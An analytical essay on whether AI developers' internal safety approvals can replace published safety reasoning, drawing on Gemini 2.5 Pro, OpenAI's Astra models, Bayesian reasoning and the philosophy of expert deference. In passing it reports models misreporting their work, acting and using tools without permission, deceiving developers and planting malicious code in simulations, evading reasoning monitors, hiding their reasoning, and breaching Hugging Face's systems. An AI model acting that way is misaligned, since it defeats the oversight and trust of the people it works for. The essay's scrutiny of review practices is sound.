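# When an AI developer's internal safety approval can stand in for published reasoning

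## What it means to say that internal reviewers approved a model

In internal review, an AI developer's staff test what a new model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and someone in the company decides whether the results are good enough to release it. The public learns about this review mainly from two kinds of document. A system card (Google calls it a "model card") comes out with a model and covers its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report comes out periodically and gives the developer's argument about the overall risk from its models, usually with redactions, which are passages the developer removed before publication. Sometimes outsiders, meaning everyone without access to the developer's confidential material, get neither document and only a bare approval, which is the company's statement that the model passed, without supporting evidence or argument.

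Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. When *Fortune* asked why, a spokesperson replied on April 2 that the model had undergone "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a card was coming. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that there was still no card a week later. Google had already agreed, at the White House in July 2023, to publish reports on major new models that covered the safety evaluations, the significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

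An outsider could learn from the spokesperson's reply that Google ran some tests, under at least two headings, before the release. The spokesperson did not say which dangers the testers looked for, what they found, what result would have stopped the release, or who judged the results. The spokesperson did not even say that anyone had approved the model. People had to infer that from being able to use it. Fortune also asked whether the British or American government AI safety institutes had tested the model, and got no answer.

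Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16, about three weeks after the release. In its six pages, Google promised a fuller technical report later, along with separate reports on dangerous capabilities. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, offered two explanations for the gaps, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Perhaps Google had released the model before finishing its safety testing and still had not finished, or perhaps it had finished and was withholding the results until the model left its "preview" stage. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". The April 2 statement is compatible with both a company that released the model before its reviewers had the evidence and one whose reviewers had the evidence and withheld it.

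### Who decides

Twelve developers had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the independent evaluation group METR. The policies differ in who has to agree before a release, so "approved" means different things at different companies, and at OpenAI it can mean several things at once.

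Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff first run automated tests and compare the scores with preset warning levels. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or asks for deeper study first. If the model crosses the "High" threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards insufficient.

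The group advises, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. They can also decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

That committee got firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company, the committee belongs to the controlling nonprofit, has "an effective approval right" over safety and security matters, and can halt a release even when the risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified in court that the committee formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data delayed other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring,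 reports this testimony in a review and notes that OpenAI has not published the contract language defining what the approval right covers.

At OpenAI, "internal reviewers approved the model" could mean that the advisory group recommended release, that the chief executive went ahead with or without its recommendation, or that the board committee chose not to step in, and an outsider would want to know which. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the advisory group. With that change, a release would at least imply that the group had not objected.

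The written procedure is also out of date. OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached a "Critical" capability level. By August 2026, it had determined that a coming system, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The company announced that it was rewriting the document only after these events, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, Not For Private Gain found the April 2025 text still unrevised. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

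Internal review can still stop a release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. Outsiders learned which trade-off worried the company, but they would need to know what standard the model had to meet to judge whether the decision was too strict or too lax.

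Anthropic builds its procedure around the risk report. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) commits the company to publishing its reasoning in these reports on whether the benefits of training and deploying its models justify the risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which analyzes the February 2026 version, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission, must approve a report when the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger that Anthropic's models add to what already exists. This rule appears to leave ordinary decisions with management. The May 2025 edition of the policy committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer as part of its internal governance.

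Since April 2026 the Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log. These powers mostly concern the argument and who checks it, whereas OpenAI's committee has a power over the release itself.

Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops Gemini, ties its review to Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which was in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, the company left approval of its response to such a model to internal bodies, including its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. The Future of Life Institute noted that the company has since extended the framework to manipulation and misalignment. The councils are made up of the company's own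 people, and the company has no counterpart to the nonprofit committee at OpenAI or the Trust at Anthropic.

### Five degrees of disclosure

Whoever decides, they decide on the basis of something. Safety reasoning is the evidence, assumptions and argument from which reviewers concluded that a deployment was acceptable. An invented example gives the parts. A developer worries that untrained people could use its new model to break into company networks, and its reviewers have the following in front of them:

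- Claim: the model gives untrained people little help in breaking into a network.
- Evidence: forty novices spend two days attacking a practice network. Of the 20 who have the model, 3 get in. Of the 20 who have only a search engine, 2 get in. Separately, a filter on the finished product blocks 980 of 1,000 harmful requests that testers wrote.
- Assumptions: the novices resemble real attackers, the practice network resembles real ones, and nobody finds a way around the filter that the testers missed.
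- Decision rule, fixed beforehand: release if the model raises the success rate by no more than 10 percentage points and the filter blocks at least 95 percent of the requests.

The success rates are 15 and 10 percent, a difference of 5 points, and the filter blocks 98 percent, so the reviewers approve. But anyone who has the whole argument can see that the trial settles little. With 20 people in each group, a 5-point difference is one person, and a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 points below zero to 25 points above it. The model could therefore be helping attackers far more than the rule allows, and the rule doesn't account for this uncertainty.

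How much of that an outsider could work out depends on what the developer publishes.

| Degree of disclosure | What the developer would publish | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare approval | "Our safety reviewers approved the model for release." | Believe it or not |
| Approval with named reviewers and criteria | Who sat on the panel, and the 10-point and 95-percent rules | Judge the panel and the rules, but not whether the model met them |
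| Summary of findings | "Novices did slightly better with the model, and the filter blocked 98 percent of harmful requests." | Compare the findings with the criteria, if those are public too, without learning that "slightly" means one person |
| Redacted argument | Claim, evidence, assumptions and rule, without the attack methods or the filter's design | Follow the argument and spot the small trial, but take the missing passages on trust |
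| Full argument | Everything, including the attack tasks and the filter's design | Check each step and repeat the trial |

This order is approximate. A redacted argument can be less useful than a good summary if the developer cuts the one assumption the argument depends on, and a summary can leave out the criteria altogether.

Google's statement of April 2 was a bare approval at most. The card two weeks later was a thin summary of findings, and Bankston complained that it lacked the results of attempts to get dangerous answers out of the model. OpenAI promises considerably more in its Preparedness Framework, including "our reasoning for the deployment decision", but reserves the right to redact or summarize its results and safeguards where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. The right to summarize lets the company keep its promise by publishing a summary of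 findings, even where a redacted argument might have been possible.

A similar gap appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a full argument, and a critic would ask for those conditions first. But OpenAI commits to publishing "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting, which could be the whole justification or a few lines of it. Anthropic's risk reports are arguments that the company publishes online after removing sensitive details, for example about its training methods and the organizations it works with.

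How much a developer publishes does not determine who else may see the unredacted version. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and other developers pledged to be open about their safety evaluations, except where openness would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Nolan and Kahn explained that developers were still to give their home governments the detail they could not publish. A developer could therefore keep the pledge by publishing one sentence and sending the full argument to its government. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information.

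A developer can also give access to an external reviewer, a person or body outside the company that sees confidential material and reports a judgement on it. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that GovAI analyzed, Anthropic sends a report on a "highly capable" model to an independent third party if it considers the public version significantly redacted.

An outsider who hears that a model passed internal review therefore needs to ask whether the approval is good evidence that the deployment is acceptable, and whether it may rightly take the place of published reasons. The answers can differ, as they may have with Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, Google DeepMind later concluded that the model had not crossed its thresholds for autonomy or for instrumental reasoning, a capability relevant to deception. If that is correct, Google judged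 those dangers correctly in March 2025, and the people who trusted its judgment were not harmed by doing so. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) nevertheless reports that lawmakers accused the company that August of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing the model without key safety information. Google could not answer that objection by showing that the model was safe.

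## How much evidence an approval gives by itself

Suppose that an outsider, before hearing about any review, gives a new deployment a 90 percent chance of being acceptable. The developer then announces that its reviewers approved it. How much more confident the outsider should become depends on how often those reviewers approve acceptable deployments and how often they approve unacceptable ones. The share of unacceptable deployments that they would approve is their false approval rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the numbers:

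P(acceptable | approved) = P(approved | acceptable) × P(acceptable) ÷ P(approved)

Out of 1,000 such deployments, 900 are acceptable and 100 are not. Reviewers who approve 98 percent of the acceptable ones let 882 through. If they also approve 30 percent of the unacceptable ones, 882 of the 912 approved deployments are acceptable, or about 96.7 percent. If they approve only 5 percent of the unacceptable ones, 882 of 887 are acceptable, or about 99.4 percent. If they approve 98 percent of the unacceptable ones too, 882 of 980 are acceptable, which is the same 90 percent the outsider started with.

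As the outsider's confidence rises from 96.7 to 99.4 percent, the chance that an approved deployment is unacceptable falls from about 1 in 30 to 1 in 177. The approval rate for acceptable deployments matters much less. If reviewers rejected a fifth of the acceptable deployments and still approved 30 percent of the unacceptable ones, the outsider would be 96.0 percent confident that an approved deployment was acceptable. Reviewers therefore make their approval more convincing by catching unacceptable deployments, not by being harder to please in general.

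A reader's confidence after an approval also depends on what they believed beforehand, so two people who trust a company's reviewers equally can still disagree about whether its model is safe. Someone who thinks that only half of such deployments are acceptable would be 77 percent confident in this one after an approval if the false approval rate is 30 percent, and 95 percent confident if the rate is 5 percent.

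### What refusals reveal

Outsiders can rarely observe a false approval rate, because measuring it requires knowing which deployments were unacceptable, including those that reviewers approved. A developer could estimate the rate by giving its reviewers some cases with known flaws, without telling them, and counting how many they approve. Without a test like that, outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, most obviously whether the reviewers ever reject a deployment.

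The table compares three kinds of review under the same assumption that one deployment in ten is unacceptable. Each kind approves 98 percent of acceptable deployments.

| Kind of review | False approval rate | Chance that an approved deployment is acceptable | Chance of 20 approvals in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 99.4% | 9% |
| Lenient | 30% | 96.7% | 16% |
| Rubber stamp | 98% | 90% | 67% |

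Twenty approvals without a refusal are about seven times as likely from a rubber stamp as from a strict review, so a spotless record should make people suspicious. The same record is less than twice as likely from a lenient review as from a strict one, so it barely distinguishes the two. Exactly one refusal in twenty decisions is also weak evidence, since its probability is 23 percent for the strict review, 31 percent for the lenient one and 27 percent for the rubber stamp.

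The reason for a refusal is more useful to an outsider than the number of refusals. Nine in ten of the rubber stamp's refusals block an acceptable deployment, while the strict and lenient reviews are right about their refusals at least 79 percent of the time. An outsider therefore wants to know what was wrong with the model, but the developer chooses whether to announce a refusal and how to describe it. Drug companies similarly chose how to describe regulators' refusals of their products.

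OpenAI gave some reasons when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI's Saachi Jain said in an interview that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

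Journalists described the decision differently. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that called it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release the model. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI will build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. It seems fair to count the decision as a refusal of one version while the project continues.

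OpenAI's decision not to launch is better evidence than another approval would have been, because OpenAI sacrificed something by making it. The company gave up a launch the day before its annual developer conference, and users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Investors had also been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which makes publicity a less likely motive, though Jackson expected some people to suggest it. Jackson gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but still considers it naive to leave such decisions to any private company, since the competitors that gain from a rival's delay may not be as careful.

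It is less clear what the refusal implies about OpenAI's false approval rate. If Jain described the faults correctly, the reviewers caught a bad model, which a purely formal review would rarely do. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many equally bad models they had approved. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results on GPT-6 Astra, the version already on the market. In simulations, that model created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. It also carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

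At release, OpenAI's public safety summary instead described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and better at staying within its authorized scope. OpenAI's and the institute's findings could both be correct, because they ran different tests. The institute also noted that GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, the institute's head of alignment testing, still found the behavior concerning because the model also attacked targets that it had stated were real. If the model behaves that way in actual use, OpenAI's approval of GPT-6 Astra may have been a false one, even though the same company refused GPT-6.1.

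GPT-6.1's successors make OpenAI's standard for approval harder to determine. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, seven weeks after the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In September, OpenAI had held GPT-6.1 back partly because it was not honest enough about its work. The problem may have been milder in November, or OpenAI may have lowered its standard. To tell which, an outsider would need GPT-6.1's scores and the score OpenAI would have accepted.

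Delays are weaker evidence than refusals. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. But OpenAI said at the same time that it would eventually release the model. If a company will eventually release a model whatever its reviewers find, their approval carries little information, although the delay may still have made the model safer.

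OpenAI stated in advance that models with Astra's abilities needed safeguards that would "robustly" keep malicious users from developing attacks on hardened critical systems, and others that would "rapidly" detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. Outsiders can compare a later approval with those requirements, but "robustly" and "rapidly" leave the reviewers a lot of discretion.

### Power to block, and what happens afterwards

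Strict reviewers may make little difference if someone else can overrule them. Suppose the strict reviewers from the table only give advice, and executives release half of the models they reject. The company then releases 52.5 percent of unacceptable models, and an outsider who learns only that a model "completed our safety process" should put the chance that it is acceptable at 94.4 percent. That is lower than the 96.7 percent for lenient reviewers whose objections are final.

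This is why it matters that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but the chief executive decides, and that the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release. Zico Kolter testified that the committee twice formally asked for a delay, which is some evidence that its members use their authority. To estimate the false approval rate, an outsider would also need to know how often the members saw a problem and still let the release go ahead.

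Later incidents can expose a false approval, but they are a slow and unreliable check. If an unacceptable deployment has a 20 percent chance of causing harm that the public hears about within a year, 20 approvals would lead to an average of 0.13 such incidents under a lenient review and 0.02 under a strict one. The most likely number is zero in both cases, so outsiders would learn very little from several years without a known incident about which review they were relying on. An incident doesn't prove that the decision was bad either, because reviewers can reasonably accept a small risk and be unlucky.

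Developers also control some of the news about incidents. Jackson notes that OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had gained access to medical data held by their government. Some of the worst known cases, including the break-in at Hugging Face, involved models that OpenAI had not released. Those cases show problems with how OpenAI contained its models during development, not with its release decisions.

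Even a good record on older models may not carry over to new ones. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at getting past monitors that read its written reasoning. If models behave better when they recognize a test, reviewers who are as careful as before will approve more unacceptable models. Mowshowitz concludes that similar alignment scores from one model to the next mean developers are losing ground. That may be too strong, since nobody knows how much awareness of being tested changed these scores, but the possibility that it did is a good reason not to assume that the false approval rate for older models still holds.

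### Several reviewers and one verdict

Developers often mention how many teams examined a model, and more reviewers can help a great deal. If three lenient reviewers make their mistakes independently, all three will approve an unacceptable deployment only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), and their joint approval raises the outsider's confidence that the deployment is acceptable to 99.7 percent.

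But reviewers inside one company usually read the same test results. Suppose the tests miss the problem in 20 percent of unacceptable deployments, so that nobody who relies on them could notice it. In the other 80 percent, each reviewer independently overlooks the problem one time in eight. Each still has a false approval rate of 30 percent, as before, but all three together now approve 20.2 percent of the unacceptable deployments, and the outsider's confidence reaches only 97.7 percent. A new set of tests could bring the false approval rate below 20 percent, but adding more reviewers can't.

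Shared incentives have the same effect. If every reviewer's career and stock depend on the launch, the pressure that sways one of them is likely to sway the others too. Experiments with auditors suggest that people can favor whoever pays them without noticing. An additional reviewer adds the most evidence when they have different data and a different employer.

Disagreement among reviewers is very informative, but a single verdict doesn't show it. In the example, a reviewer objects to only 2 percent of acceptable deployments but to 70 percent of unacceptable ones. An objection is therefore 35 times as likely when the deployment is unacceptable, while an approval is only about 3.3 times as likely when the deployment is acceptable, so one objection cancels out about three approvals. If four independent lenient reviewers split three to one in favor, an outsider who knew the vote would be back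 at the starting estimate of 90 percent. Yet the company could truthfully announce that a majority of its reviewers had approved the model, which most people would find reassuring.

Some of the disagreement occasionally becomes public. Forkast, a trade news outlet, reports that the researchers Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams voiced deep concern that GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor, and describes this as part of significant internal dissent. OpenAI's system card partly addresses the concern by reporting that monitors that see only the model's actions, not its reasoning, did better on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider who knows about both the concern and this result can ask whether monitoring actions is enough, a question that the release alone would give them no reason to ask.

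*AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios article published on November 24, 2026, reported much broader dissent (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Researchers had found some of these models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees considered the problems fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew what releasing these models would involve feared that executives would put profits first.

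An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company may hold models back even when this is costly, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Mills found serious doubt among people who know far more than outsiders do. The article is not evidence that either company has wrongly approved anything, because the models had not been released. Its sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could be a large share of the safety staff or a small share of everyone. These employees may also not be the people who would vote on a release. But if one of these models comes out next year with a statement that internal reviewers approved it, an outsider should want to know whether new evidence resolved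 the doubts or the doubters lost the argument. Until then, anyone who finds the report credible should start below 90 percent for these models.

### When the announcement and the verdict differ

All of this assumes that the reviewers gave the approval that the company announces. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, describes a counterexample in a book about OpenAI, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes the published excerpt. In the winter of 2022, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, asked for the records and found that the committee had approved only one.

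The records did not show that the other two enhancements were dangerous, and the committee may not have reached them yet. But the board was about to rely on the committee's review when the committee had not approved two of the three. *OpenAI #16*, a commentary by Mowshowitz that draws on New Yorker reporting, also cites confirmation that someone at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

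Toner complained more generally on the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes on multiple occasions. Altman replied that he disagreed with her recollection of events. Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, cited an outside law firm's review, which found that the old board had not fired Altman over concerns about product safety or security. Both replies came before Hagey's account and don't address the three enhancements, so the public has only general denials to weigh against a specific accusation. Releasing the committee's records would settle the matter.

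Misstatements like this can cancel the benefit of a strict review. Suppose reviewers have a false approval rate of 5 percent, but executives announce one in five rejections as an approval. The public then hears "approved" for 24 percent of unacceptable deployments, and the outsider's confidence falls from 99.4 to 97.4 percent. As a board member, Toner could ask for the documents, but people outside the company usually have to take the executives' word for what the reviewers decided.

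Penalties for lying make it more likely that a reported review took place and ended in approval, but they don't change the false approval rate. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is not much for a company with billions in revenue, though a public finding that it lied would cost it more. But a penalty can only deter statements that are definite enough to be false, and "Our reviewers approved this model" is true even if the reviewers approve everything.

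Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such talk can convey. In their best-known example, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and sends a receiver a message about it. The receiver then chooses an action, also between 0 and 1, and wants it to match the number. The sender wants the action to be higher than the number by a fixed amount, called the bias.

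The number could be how safe an AI model is, and the action could be how much the public trusts it. With a bias of 0.1, the developer can credibly convey only whether the model is below or above 0.3. The public responds to "low" with a trust of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.3 would like a trust of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the developer tried to give more precise reports, it would gain by exaggerating, and the public would stop believing them. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the developer can't credibly convey anything about the model's safety.

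A company that wants every release accepted, whatever its reviewers found, has a very large bias. Real developers have a smaller one, because they lose customers and invite regulation if a model does serious harm, they will need people to believe them about the next model, and employees may contradict them in public. How far these pressures bring a developer's interests closer to the public's is a matter of judgment about each company. Giving up the October launch was a costly signal, whereas Jain's remark that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for safety is cheap talk.

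### What silence reveals

Outsiders can check a developer's evidence, at least partly, but not its assurances. When a company announces an approval without publishing the evidence for it, the classic answer from economics is to assume the worst. That answer comes from Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

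Suppose a developer's evidence is a score from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), each equally likely. The developer can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one. If outsiders treat a silent developer as average, they assume a 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 do better by publishing. The silent ones then have a 1, a 2 or a 3, which average 2, so developers with a 3 publish too. That leaves the 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so the 2s also publish. Only developers with a 1 stay silent, so outsiders know that a silent developer has a 1.

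The argument depends on outsiders being sure that the developer has a score to publish. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows that when they are unsure, the process can stop before every score is published. Suppose half of all developers never finished their tests. Developers with a 1 or a 2 can now hide among them. The score outsiders should expect from a silent developer rises to about 2.6, so developers with a 1 or a 2 do better by staying silent, and the process stops there. Silence is still bad news on average, but outsiders can no longer use it to identify the worst cases.

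Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to Dye's case, because Kevin Bankston could not tell whether tests were unfinished or results were being withheld. A developer may also have good evidence that it cannot publish without revealing trade secrets or dangerous details, which makes its silence even harder to interpret. Outsiders can narrow the possibilities by getting the developer to commit in advance to a list of tests and a date for the results. Once a company confirms that it ran a test, outsiders can rule out the possibility that it has no result to publish.

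People may also draw the wrong conclusion from silence even when the classic argument applies. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), pairing participants at random over 45 rounds. In each round, the sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, and senders earned more the higher it was. Because every sender had a number and everyone knew it, receivers should have guessed 1 when the sender said nothing.

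Senders revealed high numbers and often kept low ones to themselves. Withholding helped them because receivers, on average, guessed too high when they got no number. Senders predicted these guesses fairly accurately and withheld more when they expected higher guesses. The researchers also varied whether players learned the true number after each round. When players got this feedback over many rounds, receivers became more skeptical and senders revealed more.

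A game with five numbers is much simpler than a safety review, and a developer may have reasons for silence that the senders in the game lacked. But people who read AI companies' announcements rarely get feedback. They seldom learn what a withheld result was, and it may take years to discover that an approval was false, if anyone ever does. They are therefore likely to keep giving silent developers too much credit, and a developer with mediocre results has good reason to expect this.

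## Believing an approval and being owed the reasons for it

People accept most expert verdicts without seeing the reasons for them. Philosophers call this deference: accepting a conclusion because of who reached it and how, without assessing the reasons oneself. A developer that wants outsiders to defer to its internal review could argue like this:

1. The reviewers know more about the model than outsiders do.
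2. The reviewers are competent and honest.
3. Outsiders could not assess the safety reasoning even if they had it.
4. Therefore outsiders should accept the verdict.

The philosopher John Hardwig gives the best-known defense of this kind of reasoning in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number. They had to trust one another. Hardwig argues that if experts need to do this within their own field, a layperson can rationally believe something because they have good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it. He adds that people who insist on working everything out for themselves end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

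AI developers divide the work of safety review in much the same way. OpenAI's advisory group reads reports on tests that other staff ran, and the chief executive reads the group's recommendation, so the person who approves the release is deferring too. Outsiders who accept the approval extend this chain of deference, which Hardwig insists has to end with someone who has the evidence.

### More information or better judgment

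Someone can "know more" in two ways. Ned Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, separates "database experts", who have more information, from "analyst experts", who are better at working out what information supports. Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. Normally a listener trusts both her information and her judgment, so if she puts the chance of rain at 60 percent, the listener does too. If she is obviously drunk, she still has the information, but the listener should be wary of her judgment.

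Reviewers inside a company almost certainly have more information about its model than anyone else, but it is less clear that they have better judgment. In the invented trial with forty novices, a statistician who had seen the numbers but never used the model could have told the reviewers that the trial was too small. The developer can share its information, so having more of it is at least as good a reason to publish as to ask for deference. Better judgment would be a stronger reason to defer, because judgment is much harder to share, but the developer would have to show that its reviewers have better judgment than statisticians and security specialists elsewhere.

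Outsiders sometimes have information that the reviewers lack. In another of Elga's examples, the listener has secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5 percent. The listener should adopt the probability that she would give if she knew. If H is the claim that it will rain, P′ is the forecaster's set of probabilities, and X is the listener's extra information, then:

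P(H | the forecaster's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

Suppose an AI developer's reviewers estimate a 1 percent chance that their model will help someone shut down a typical hospital's network within a year, assuming the hospital installs security updates within a week. A hospital that takes six months needs a different estimate, perhaps 8 percent. If the developer publishes the assumption and how the estimate changes with it, the hospital can estimate its own risk. It can't do that from the approval alone, however much it trusts the reviewers.

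An approval also includes a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable. Fileva argues in *What Do Experts Know* that expert opinions often contain value judgments from outside the expert's field. A security specialist may be the best person to estimate the 8 percent but have no special knowledge of whether faster software development is worth that risk to a hospital.

### Reasons to doubt the reviewers

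Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure from them. Internal reviewers have a stake in the outcome because their employer sells the product. Hardwig adds that bias matters less when experts argue with one another, since they can test each other's arguments and detect bias. A company that publishes only an approval removes this protection, because outside experts can't test its argument any better than laypeople can.

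Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that can justify a novice in trusting one expert more than another: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A bare approval contains no arguments, and if the developer doesn't name its reviewers, outsiders can't look up their credentials.

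Agreement among reviewers adds less when they share evidence and incentives. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to argue that, in the extreme case, a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert would be equally likely to follow the first whether the first was right or wrong. David Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this is not true in general. For example, someone who follows an expert may have chosen that expert carefully, and that choice is some evidence in the expert's favor. This is less reassuring when a company's management chooses the reviewers.

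On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study in the Journal of the American Medical Association of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The company-sponsored researchers may have been biased, or companies may have mostly paid for studies of drugs they already expected to do well. Either way, readers should give less weight to a favorable report if a drug company sponsored it, and the same goes for a favorable safety review from an AI developer.

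Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. Most people today cannot work out whether a solar eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has earned some trust from people who know no astronomy.

Safety verdicts are rarely easy to check, because there is no day when everyone can see whether a model was acceptable. Developers could make their record easier to judge by publishing predictions with dates, for example that outside testers will need at least 100 hours to get past a new filter. If the testers need only two hours, anyone can see that the reviewers were wrong, even without understanding the filter.

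### Who could assess the reasoning

Most individual outsiders could not assess the reasoning. Hardwig, for example, admits that he can't even read the books and articles that support his own belief in relativity. But outsiders as a group could assess it, because they include statisticians, security researchers, biologists and former employees of AI developers. Suppose 30 qualified people read a developer's argument and each has an independent 10 percent chance of noticing a particular mistake. There is a 96 percent chance that at least one of them will notice it, and everyone else can then defer to that reader.

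Hardwig says that a layperson can check on one expert by asking another whether the first one's reasons are good. The second expert can answer properly only after seeing those reasons. A developer that withholds its reasons because the public would not understand them is also withholding them from the people who could have explained them to the public.

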